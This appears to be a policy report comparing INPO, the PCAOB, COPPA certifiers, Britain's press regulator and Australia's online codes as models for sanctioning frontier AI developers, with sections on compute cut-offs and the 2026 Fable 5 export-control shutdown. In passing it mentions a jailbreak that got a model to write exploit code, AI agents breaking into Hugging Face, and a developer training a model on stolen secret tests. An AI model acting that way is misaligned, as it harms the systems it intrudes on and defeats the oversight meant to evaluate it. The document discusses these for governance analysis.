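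The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine a utility or shut a reactor. It inspects each plant about every two years and gives it a grade from 1 (best) to 5, which it doesn't publish. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives (26 at the time) in a private room once a year and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot.

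Utilities need INPO mainly because of insurance. Federal rules require them to insure their plants for the cost of cleaning up after an accident, and most of that cover comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the industry owns. NEIL charges less for plants with top INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried to leave when the Deepwater Horizon commission wrote its report, but the commission expected NEIL's board to discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

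Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, tested INPO's influence. The fullest account of what INPO did is a January 1988 letter from its president, Zack Pate, to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant. The company's president forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC; Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors told the company's top two executives in December 1984 that the plant was getting worse. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again when managers responded defensively. In April 1986, after operators mishandled the control rods, he met the top two executives privately. The plant's grade improved from 5 to 4 at a third inspection that October.

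The NRC was escalating too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors, having already penalised it three times in 1983 and 1984. In November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately, but neither the penalties nor the meeting fixed the plant's problems.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors at Peach Bottom to shut down. The Deepwater Horizon commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the order and that an INPO grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. Pate's chronology contradicts the second claim, because Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after its first 5. According to an NRC paper, the agency acted on information it received that month about operators sleeping in the control room.

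The information came from six engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric in late 1986 to make its crews more professional. They worked shifts alongside the operators. When they told managers what they had seen and nothing changed, they went to the NRC. Pate mentions no earlier INPO finding that operators were asleep. This one case gives some support to Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, because people who were there every night noticed what visiting inspectors had missed.

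INPO had more influence once the reactors were shut down. To restart them, the company submitted a recovery plan in August 1987 that mostly blamed the operators. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the improvements wouldn't last because headquarters hadn't changed. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another 5 rating.

In December the company refused to let INPO read the interviews from its internal investigation. Unlike FINRA, INPO had no legal power to demand such records. Pate telephoned the company's president and insisted, and three days later an INPO manager read a seven-inch stack of documents. They included reports of rubber-band fights in the control room and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

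Pate's letter followed a month later. He called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and noted that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. INPO had no heavy sanction left, so it informed the organisations that could still impose one, as in Braithwaite's "networked escalation".

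Austin told the NRC on 29 January 1988 that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. In March the company announced that its chairman and chief executive would retire in April, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). The revised restart plan adopted two of Pate's recommendations, according to an NRC summary.

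It's hard to divide the credit between INPO and the NRC. According to an NRC assessment, the company produced a comprehensive plan only after "considerable prodding" by the agency and outside organisations. INPO supplied much of the criticism of headquarters, but the NRC controlled when the company could restart its reactors. INPO had made many of the same criticisms for more than two years while the plant was running and earning money, with little effect.

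The NRC allowed a restart in 1989, after two years. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history but tiny compared with the cost of the shutdown. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the company chose not to contest the fine.

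The NRC handled the suspension itself less well. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review for Congress, found that the agency's restart decisions were reasonable but that it needed criteria for making them. An AI body that suspended a developer without stating what would end the suspension would invite the same complaint, probably in court. The NRC also cited INPO's report as one reason it didn't need to hold the formal hearings that petitioners had requested. Cooperation between the two bodies therefore helped deprive outsiders of a chance to question the company in public.

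INPO's methods would be harder to use on AI developers. In the 1980s a utility in Pennsylvania didn't compete for customers with one in Georgia, so their executives could hear each other's grades without gaining a commercial advantage. If Google learned that OpenAI had received a poor grade, its sales staff could use that to win customers. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected similar trouble in the oil industry, where companies guard their technology and worry about antitrust suits.

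INPO's staffing would be easier to copy. It matched industry salaries and borrowed inspectors from its members. Its budget was $99 million in 2010, which the utilities split according to how many reactors each owned. A few large AI developers could easily afford that, but borrowed inspectors would be examining their employers' direct rivals.

### Auditing: Andersen, KPMG and the remaining four

Before 2002 the big American audit firms mostly checked each other's work. In 2001 Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest, and passed it. The same year Andersen paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had overstated its profits.

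Enron, an energy company that Arthur Andersen audited, collapsed in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in March 2002 prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice. Clients began leaving at once, because a company gains little from an audit that investors don't trust. A jury convicted Andersen in June. SEC rules bar convicted felons from auditing public companies, so the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the US, gave up that work by the end of August.

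The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 (Weil, 2005, *KPMG to Pay $456 Million In Settlement on Tax Shelters*), but by then the firm had no audit business left. The D.C. Circuit later worried about the same kind of irreversible damage in the *Alpine* case. Andersen's clients left before the verdict, so delaying the formal penalty wouldn't necessarily have saved the firm. Regulators had also tried few sanctions between a $7 million settlement and the charge that destroyed it.

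The four remaining large firms audited companies that made about 99% of US public companies' sales. Three years later prosecutors had a strong case against one of them, KPMG. According to the Justice Department, KPMG had sold tax shelters that created more than $11 billion in false losses for wealthy clients, and had earned at least $115 million in fees. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade paper, reports the government's allegation that KPMG's leaders approved the shelters despite warnings from the firm's own tax experts.

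KPMG fought the investigation at first, while Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers paid up to $20 million to settle similar matters (The New York Sun's *KPMG Set To Pay $456M To Avoid Prosecution*). A conviction would have barred KPMG from auditing public companies (Accounting Today's *KPMG Agrees to $456M Shelter Settlement*). In August 2005 the firm admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million, and prosecutors deferred the charge until the end of 2006, provided it kept to the terms. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) also announced charges against nine individuals, including the firm's former deputy chairman.

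KPMG's payment was about four times the fees it was known to have earned. On those figures, it would deter a firm that expected at least a one-in-four chance of having to pay. The deal also imposed an outside monitor and restricted KPMG's tax business. Nicolaisen (2005), in *Statement of Donald Nicolaisen, SEC Chief Accountant, Regarding KPMG LLP Agreement*, noted the same day that KPMG had told the SEC it no longer sold such services. KPMG kept its clients, and four large auditors remained in the market.

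Punishing individuals instead of the firm proved difficult. The government charged more former KPMG staff, but in 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 of them because prosecutors had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees.

By then the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had given auditors a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit whose members the SEC appoints. Listed companies and brokers pay for it, so an audit firm can't threaten to withhold its funding. Because auditors don't control it, this form of co-regulation is closer to government regulation than to self-regulation. Audit firms must register with the PCAOB before they can audit US-listed companies, and the proposed AI bodies have no such register.

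The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has removed audit firms. In November 2024 it revoked the registration of a Chinese firm that had repeatedly broken reporting rules and refused to cooperate with an investigation (PCAOB, *All Enforcement Updates*). In July 2025 it permanently revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, and barred its owner (PCAOB). But when Baker Tilly, a much larger American firm, broke quality-control rules, the PCAOB fined it $500,000. It has never revoked the registration of any of the four largest US audit firms.

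That contrast doesn't prove favouritism, because small firms may commit worse offences, and some ignore the regulator altogether, which a large firm with a legal department rarely does. The KPMG case is better evidence. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, from former PCAOB employees it had hired and one person who still worked there. Staff then improved the paperwork on those audits, which directly defeated the purpose of the inspections. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, but the firm stayed registered. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it obtained a standards body's secret tests and trained its model to pass them.

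The PCAOB has used mid-level sanctions against large firms more often. Its penalties reached a record of nearly $35.5 million in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity 2024 Year in Review*. Of that, $25 million was a fine on KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of staff had cheated in training exams. The PCAOB also ordered 11% of the firms it sanctioned over audits that year to hire an independent consultant.

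Critics consider this too little. *How an Agency You've Never Heard of Is Leaving the Economy*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, calls the PCAOB a "feckless enforcer". Sanctioned auditors also often stay at their firms. Ho's *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions* examines cases brought by the PCAOB and the SEC between 2003 and 2019. A year after the order, 26% of the sanctioned auditors at the four largest firms still worked for the same firm, as did 43% of those at other firms.

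The inspection results have recently improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates a 1-in-14,000 chance that random variation explains the fall in serious faults at the four largest firms between 2024 and 2025. The auditors may have got better or the inspectors may have become more lenient, but nobody is sure. An AI body that reported fewer breaches each year would face the same question, and could answer it only if outsiders could repeat some of its inspections.

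Other countries have suspended very large audit firms. Japan's financial regulator barred ChuoAoyama, the local affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers, from doing statutory audits for two months in 2006 after some of its partners helped a client falsify its accounts. Many clients left and the firm dissolved the next year, which suggests that a short suspension can have the same effect as removal. In 2024 China suspended PricewaterhouseCoopers' mainland affiliate for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande. So a government can suspend one of a handful of large firms, at least where its clients can move to the others.

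### Children's privacy: certifiers under the FTC

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires American websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. It also lets the FTC approve private safe-harbour programmes. A company that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule. The FTC approved seven programmes between 2001 and 2014.

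A programme approved under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act can discipline a member or remove it. Membership is optional, so its value depends on what happens to companies that don't join. They can face large penalties under the Act, such as the $275 million that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, paid in 2022. In 2016, New York's attorney general collected $835,000 from Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart over tracking technology on children's sites. Hasbro had a similar problem but paid no penalty because it belonged to an approved programme.

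The advertising industry's programme terminated the membership of Miniclip, a Swiss games company, in 2015. Miniclip kept operating and continued to claim membership until 2019. The FTC charged it with deception and settled in 2020 for an order without a fine. Removal from the programme ended Miniclip's legal protection but didn't drive away its customers, who evidently didn't check whether it was still a member.

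The FTC also supervises the certifiers, though it took a long time to act against one. In early 2021 its staff warned Aristotle International, which had run an approved programme since 2012, that it might not be monitoring its members properly and could lose its approval. Aristotle withdrew, and in August the FTC removed it from its list of approved programmes. This was the first removal since the scheme began. Aristotle's members lost their protection unless they joined another programme.

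Ball's plan for AI relies on much the same sanction against certifiers. Aristotle's members could tolerate this sanction because six other programmes remained. If there were two or three AI certifiers and five developers, Ball's licensing commission would have to consider whether the other certifiers had enough staff to take on a new developer quickly.

The FTC was gentler with TRUSTe, a larger certifier that ran a children's programme alongside its general privacy seals. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked certified sites every year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Under a settlement announced in November 2014, TRUSTe paid $200,000 and accepted extra reporting duties, but it kept its approval under COPPA. In 2017 it paid New York another $100,000 because its scans of children's sites had missed many pages.

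TRUSTe was paid by the sites it certified, just as Gujarat's auditors were paid by the factories they audited. It may also have attracted less trustworthy sites. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its ordinary privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The FTC could punish TRUSTe for false claims about its checks, but deception law gave the agency little control over how strict those checks were.

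Frazier proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which several private evaluation bodies would each specialise in one kind of danger and answer to an existing federal agency. He wants a common federal minimum standard because developers might otherwise choose the most lenient body. COPPA has had such a minimum from the start, because each programme's guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule. Aristotle's case suggests that an agency also has to check whether certifiers apply the minimum. Until the FTC amended its rule in 2025, the programmes didn't have to publish lists of their members.

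### Newspapers: the Press Complaints Commission

Britain's newspaper and magazine publishers set up the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991, after a government committee threatened them with a statutory regulator. The PCC was self-regulation rather than co-regulation, so its history shows what can happen when no public authority is in place to step in if an industry body fails.

Publishers paid for the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), and serving editors wrote its code. When a newspaper broke the code, the PCC could make it print a critical ruling but couldn't fine anyone or order compensation. A publisher needed the PCC's approval only to the extent that the whole industry feared legislation, and that fear faded. In 1993 the lawyer who had led the government committee judged the PCC ineffective and recommended a statutory tribunal, but the government decided against it.

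Membership of the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) seemed to do little to restrain Northern & Shell, which owned the *Daily Express* and the *Daily Star*. In 2008 its papers paid £550,000 to the parents of Madeleine McCann, a missing child, who had gone to court rather than to the PCC after the papers published more than 100 false or defamatory articles. The editor of the *Express* was sitting on the PCC at the time.

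In January 2011, the company stopped paying its fees to the PCC after a dispute over them, and the PCC excluded the company's papers from the system. The papers sold as before, but the exclusion hurt their readers, whom the PCC was supposed to protect, because they could no longer complain to it about those papers.

Mitch and colleagues expect developers to join an industry-led certification scheme mainly because staying out would put their reputations at risk. Northern & Shell evidently thought it could bear that risk. Meta might decide the same about the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a founding member could do so later.

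The PCC didn't last much longer, mainly because of how it had handled phone hacking rather than because one publisher had left. In 2009 it investigated allegations that *News of the World* journalists had hacked people's voicemail. It relied largely on what the newspaper told it, and reported no evidence that the practice went beyond one reporter and a private investigator. In July 2011 the *Guardian* revealed that the paper had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl, and the PCC withdrew its report within days. A public inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson concluded in November 2012 that the PCC had failed and had never really been a regulator.

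The Independent Press Standards Organisation replaced the Press Complaints Commission in September 2014, with power to fine publishers up to £1 million. Publishers that join, including Northern & Shell, sign contracts that make the fines enforceable. The organisation didn't fine anyone in its first ten years.

Parliament had also tried to create a backstop with a 2013 law that would have made publishers outside an officially recognised regulator pay both sides' legal costs in many cases, even when they won. No government brought the costs provision into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Most large publishers stayed outside the recognised system throughout, so the unused provision seems to have worked no better than the threat of new legislation.

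In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that left the largest American investment banks to assess much of their own risk, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, after Bear Stearns had failed, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The programme covered only a few very large companies, and because they could decline supervision, the SEC had little power over them.

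### Online platforms: Australia's codes

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for eight kinds of online business, from social media to internet providers. The eSafety Commissioner, a public official, decides whether each draft protects the community well enough. If it does, she registers it, and the code binds every company of that kind, including those outside the associations. If it doesn't, she can write a binding standard instead.

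The associations therefore controlled no register and could not expel anyone. Companies still wanted approval, because an approved code let them write the rules they would have to follow. Once a code or standard is in force, the Commissioner can seek penalties in court, and since late 2024 the maximum for a company has been A$49.5 million.

The associations submitted eight codes on the worst illegal material, such as child abuse images and terrorist propaganda. In June 2023 the Commissioner accepted five. She held back the code for search engines because Google and Microsoft had begun adding generative AI to their search services after the drafting started. The associations revised the code to cover AI-generated material, and she registered it that September.

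The Commissioner rejected the other two drafts, which covered messaging services and a broad group of websites, apps and file storage, mainly because they didn't commit services such as email and online storage to detecting known child abuse images. She wrote her own standards instead, which took effect in December 2024. During the consultation, companies objected that her draft standards might weaken encryption, and the final versions made clear that companies didn't have to break it. The industry could still influence the rules, but the Commissioner now decided which objections to accept.

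The regulator was slow to carry out its threat to replace rejected codes. Its standards took effect eighteen months after the rejection, a year longer than the accepted codes needed. AI developers might release several generations of models in that time. A frontier AI law could shorten the gap by including a basic standard that applies until the regulator approves an industry draft.

In the next round, the associations drafted nine codes to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. The Commissioner asked for stronger commitments, then registered all nine in 2025. The industry may have learned from the earlier rejections what she would refuse. She may also have wanted to avoid writing more standards herself. Two rounds aren't enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

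The standard for websites and apps already applies to some AI services. One British company's services made fake nude images of real people, including schoolchildren. In 2025 the Commissioner warned the company that it faced a large penalty, and by November it had blocked Australian users. Hugging Face also tightened its terms after she raised concerns about models people could download from it. Neither company was a frontier developer, and the British company gave up only its Australian business.

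### The five cases compared

In the table, the last column gives a feature of frontier AI that the older industry lacked.

| Case | Heaviest sanction | Why firms needed approval | What happened after defiance | Shared with frontier AI | Missing from the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO and Peach Bottom | A bad grade, disclosed to peers, the insurer and the NRC | Insurance, and later help with restarting the reactors | The NRC shut the plant for two years; its top executives left | One firm's accident can harm the whole industry | Direct competition between the firms for customers |
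| PCAOB and the large auditors | Revoked registration | No firm can audit US-listed companies without it | Small firms lost registration; large ones paid fines | A few large firms that customers can't easily replace | A failure that could kill people |
| COPPA programmes | Removal from the programme; the FTC can also remove a certifier | Protection from penalties | Miniclip kept trading; Aristotle withdrew under pressure; TRUSTe paid $200,000 | Private certifiers that depend on fees from the firms they check | A market with only a handful of firms to certify |
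| Press Complaints Commission | A critical ruling that the paper had to print | Fear of a new law | Northern & Shell left and kept publishing | A large firm can leave a voluntary body and keep its customers | Reliance on a few suppliers of advanced chips |
| Australia's online codes | Court penalties, sought by the Commissioner | The chance to write their own rules | The Commissioner replaced two of eight codes | Global companies, some of them also AI developers | Serious danger from a product before its release |

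## Market and compute access as a sanction on AI developers

By early December 2026, no industry body could take away anything a frontier developer needed to do business, but a US government order in June had led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for almost three weeks. The episode is the best evidence so far on whether anyone can use a developer's dependence on its market as a sanction of last resort. There is less evidence about computing power, because no supplier appears to have cut off a frontier developer.

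### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable went on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme, according to Fortune (2026).

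Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the US. The order would last until the department replaced it, and breaking it could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models running.

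Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified the directive. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's own small and much weaker Haiku 4.5.

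David Sacks gave the government's side, saying that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing office. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought even very strong safeguards were too weak for this model.

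On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refused harmless requests from programmers more often.

Lutnick's letter ending the controls listed Anthropic's commitments. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports three: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and a large allocation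 of computing power.

The order worked quickly as a sanction. Within three weeks, a large developer had changed its product and accepted duties that covered models it hadn't built yet. But nobody outside the talks could have known beforehand what would end the suspension, a fault that congressional reviewers had also found in the Peach Bottom shutdown. The undertakings are also vague, so it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "work diligently" with the government, and just as hard for the company to prove compliance.

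### Whether using a model is an export

BIS can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

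Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using Fable from abroad legally counts as an export. Sending a model's weights abroad would be an export, but Fable's customers never receive the weights. They type a question and get an answer, while the model stays on its servers.

The letter also relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a vast number of questions. But the rules exclude finished software from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with a lot of effort,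 work backwards from it to the source code.

The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the letter restricted people from every country and didn't explain what military use the models had.

Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to catch such answers, which is in dispute.

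No court had ruled on the question when the controls ended. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the order, and the withdrawal probably left the judge little to decide. These legal doubts didn't weaken the sanction in the short run. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it within hours, because refusing would have risked prosecution while a court considered an untested theory. A developer with more time or a worse relationship with the government might sue, and if it won, BIS would lose much of this power.

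### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI delayed the public release of its next model, GPT-5.6, without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later, at the government's request, the company released it only to a small group of partners. The public release followed on 9 July.

There are conflicting accounts of the government's role. The Information reports that Altman told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", and Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write that customers needed government clearance before getting access. OpenAI's public post described the arrangement more mildly, as sharing its partners' identities with the government, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. When the wider release came, a White House official said in a statement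 to Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", citing an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models.

That order sets up a voluntary process in which developers may show a model to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler's testimony made it sound less voluntary. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process.

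This looks like an example of the enforcement pyramid, since officials made a polite request to a developer that had just seen what happened to a rival. Altman said OpenAI made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026). But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable shutdown, so it might have agreed to a staggered launch even without the threat.

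Altman accepted the testing but objected to the government "picking the customers". He had a point, because early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable, and an official who chooses which banks get it also chooses which banks stay exposed. People would have more reason to suspect an industry body that made the same choice, since its members compete for those customers.

### A landlord's threat and a customer's ban

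In May 2026 SpaceX leased Colossus 1, a large data centre in Memphis, to Anthropic. Elon Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Euronews (2026) reports that the condition wasn't in the press release and that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract. Willison (*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, 2026) supposes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and considers this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

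Musk would be a poor judge of that because SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, which competes with Claude, and because Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days earlier in the year. His post is still evidence that a supplier thinks it could take back a data centre from a frontier developer, though not that any supplier has done so.

The Pentagon, a very large customer, went further earlier in 2026, when it tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stopped dealing with it. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court in June, and Rozenshtein calls the attempt legally dubious. When the Fable order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Losing the Pentagon as a customer didn't close Anthropic. But Hegseth's remark made it harder to believe that the Fable order was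 only about safety, and a developer that suspects a vendetta has less reason to think that compliance will end it.

### Who owns the computers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five of the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Estimated use, December 2025 | 90% range | Where most of it comes from |
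|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The companies that rent computing capacity to AI developers include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. SpaceX now also rents capacity to Google and Anthropic. Some developers may come to depend less on renting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want computing capacity of their own, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

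Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. An order to all five companies would therefore reach most of the world's supply, but a developer cut off by only one of them could look for capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of world capacity, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. However, a developer couldn't move a million chips' worth of work in a week, and most of the capacity it doesn't use is already in use by others.

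### What a cloud provider can see and stop

The idea of using cloud providers as enforcers is older than the current disputes. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that providers should secure AI systems, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and act against those that break the rules.

Researchers have argued that a compute provider can do much of the monitoring without reading anyone's data. The provider already knows who the customer is and how many chips they rent and for how long, and it can observe network traffic and hardware use. It can use this information to estimate how much computing a job has used and whether the job is training a model or running one for users. It can't tell from this information whether the model is dangerous or whether the developer has skipped a safety test, so an industry body or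 agency would have to establish a breach by other means.

Two things have made the provider's task harder than this suggests. A developer that rents computing power from several providers shows each of them only part of its work. Developers also now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successes. This involves running the model repeatedly, which can look like ordinary use.

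A cloud provider can close a developer's account or disconnect a group of its machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, so any of them could stop selling a model without cutting off the machines Anthropic rents. None of these steps destroys the developer's copies of its weights.

US governments have tried several rules on access to compute and AI models, and dropped most of them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and President Trump revoked the AI executive order that called for the reporting requirement on his first day. Another Biden rule put the weights of advanced models on the export control list, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)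 rescinded it in May 2025. On the same day, BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to let certain customers, including companies based in China, train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet.

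These measures all concern foreign customers. None tells Amazon or Microsoft what to do about an American developer that has failed a safety test.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). The bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order developers to install the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop that doubts this would be as simple as it sounds. The bill is meant for emergencies, but enforcers could use the same controls to punish developers. The Fable order became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no way to obey it more narrowly. If a developer could already turn off a model for one country, or for new customers only, an enforcer would have options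 short of a full shutdown.

### Stopping service, training or growth

Cutting off "compute" can mean at least three different things, and they fall on different people.

Halting all of a developer's models immediately costs it revenue and forces everyone who has built them into their work to find a substitute. Withdrawing one model is much milder. During the Fable shutdown, customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, and they had been using Fable for only three days, so no hospital had come to depend on it.

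Halting training does not interrupt service to existing customers. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, according to Epoch AI, and in 2025 roughly half its capacity went to research and training. If the split is still the same, a 30-day halt to research and training would leave about $2 billion of computing idle. The real loss could be smaller, because OpenAI might use the spare machines to serve customers, or much larger if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

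A total halt would also stop safety work. Anthropic, for example, had to train a new filter before it could sell Fable again. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, which Rozenshtein thought might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Any order to stop training should therefore exempt work to fix safety problems, and someone would need to check that the exempted work was for that purpose.

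Refusing a developer new computing capacity is the slowest of the three sanctions and perhaps the most underrated. OpenAI's computing fleet has roughly tripled each year, from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. A company growing at that rate would finish a six-month freeze with about 58% of the capacity it would otherwise have had. Its customers would keep their service, although it might slow down as more people signed up. The lost capacity would affect the developer's plans for its next model, which is usually where a safety body wants its attention. A freeze suits a developer that keeps filing incident reports late or refuses to let auditors in, but it is useless in an emergency because it leaves a dangerous model running.

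### When the supplier is a rival or an investor

Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computers, sells its models and develops competing ones. Amazon's researchers also found the jailbreak that led to the Fable order. Nothing in the record shows that Amazon acted in bad faith, and as an investor it stood to lose from the shutdown. But if Amazon had also been able to decide the penalty, any finding it made about Anthropic would have been suspect. Google is in much the same position.

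A competitor may report a fault, as Amazon did, but a public authority rather than the supplier should judge it and send the same order to every provider. Providers that comply would need legal protection from suits for breach of contract. Providers that acted by agreement among themselves would not have that protection, and could face a claim for organising a group boycott.

Contracts might achieve some of this without a statute. A cloud agreement could say that the provider will refuse new capacity if an independent panel finds a serious breach of a published standard. This would be more credible than Musk's condition because the panel would judge the breach. It would work only if most large providers used the same clause, and such coordination between competitors would probably raise antitrust questions.

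### Developers that own their data centres

No outside supplier can shut Google out of its own data centers. The government could order Google itself to stop a training run, but no independent supplier could confirm that the machines had stopped. Compute sanctions would be similarly hard to enforce against Meta and SpaceXAI.

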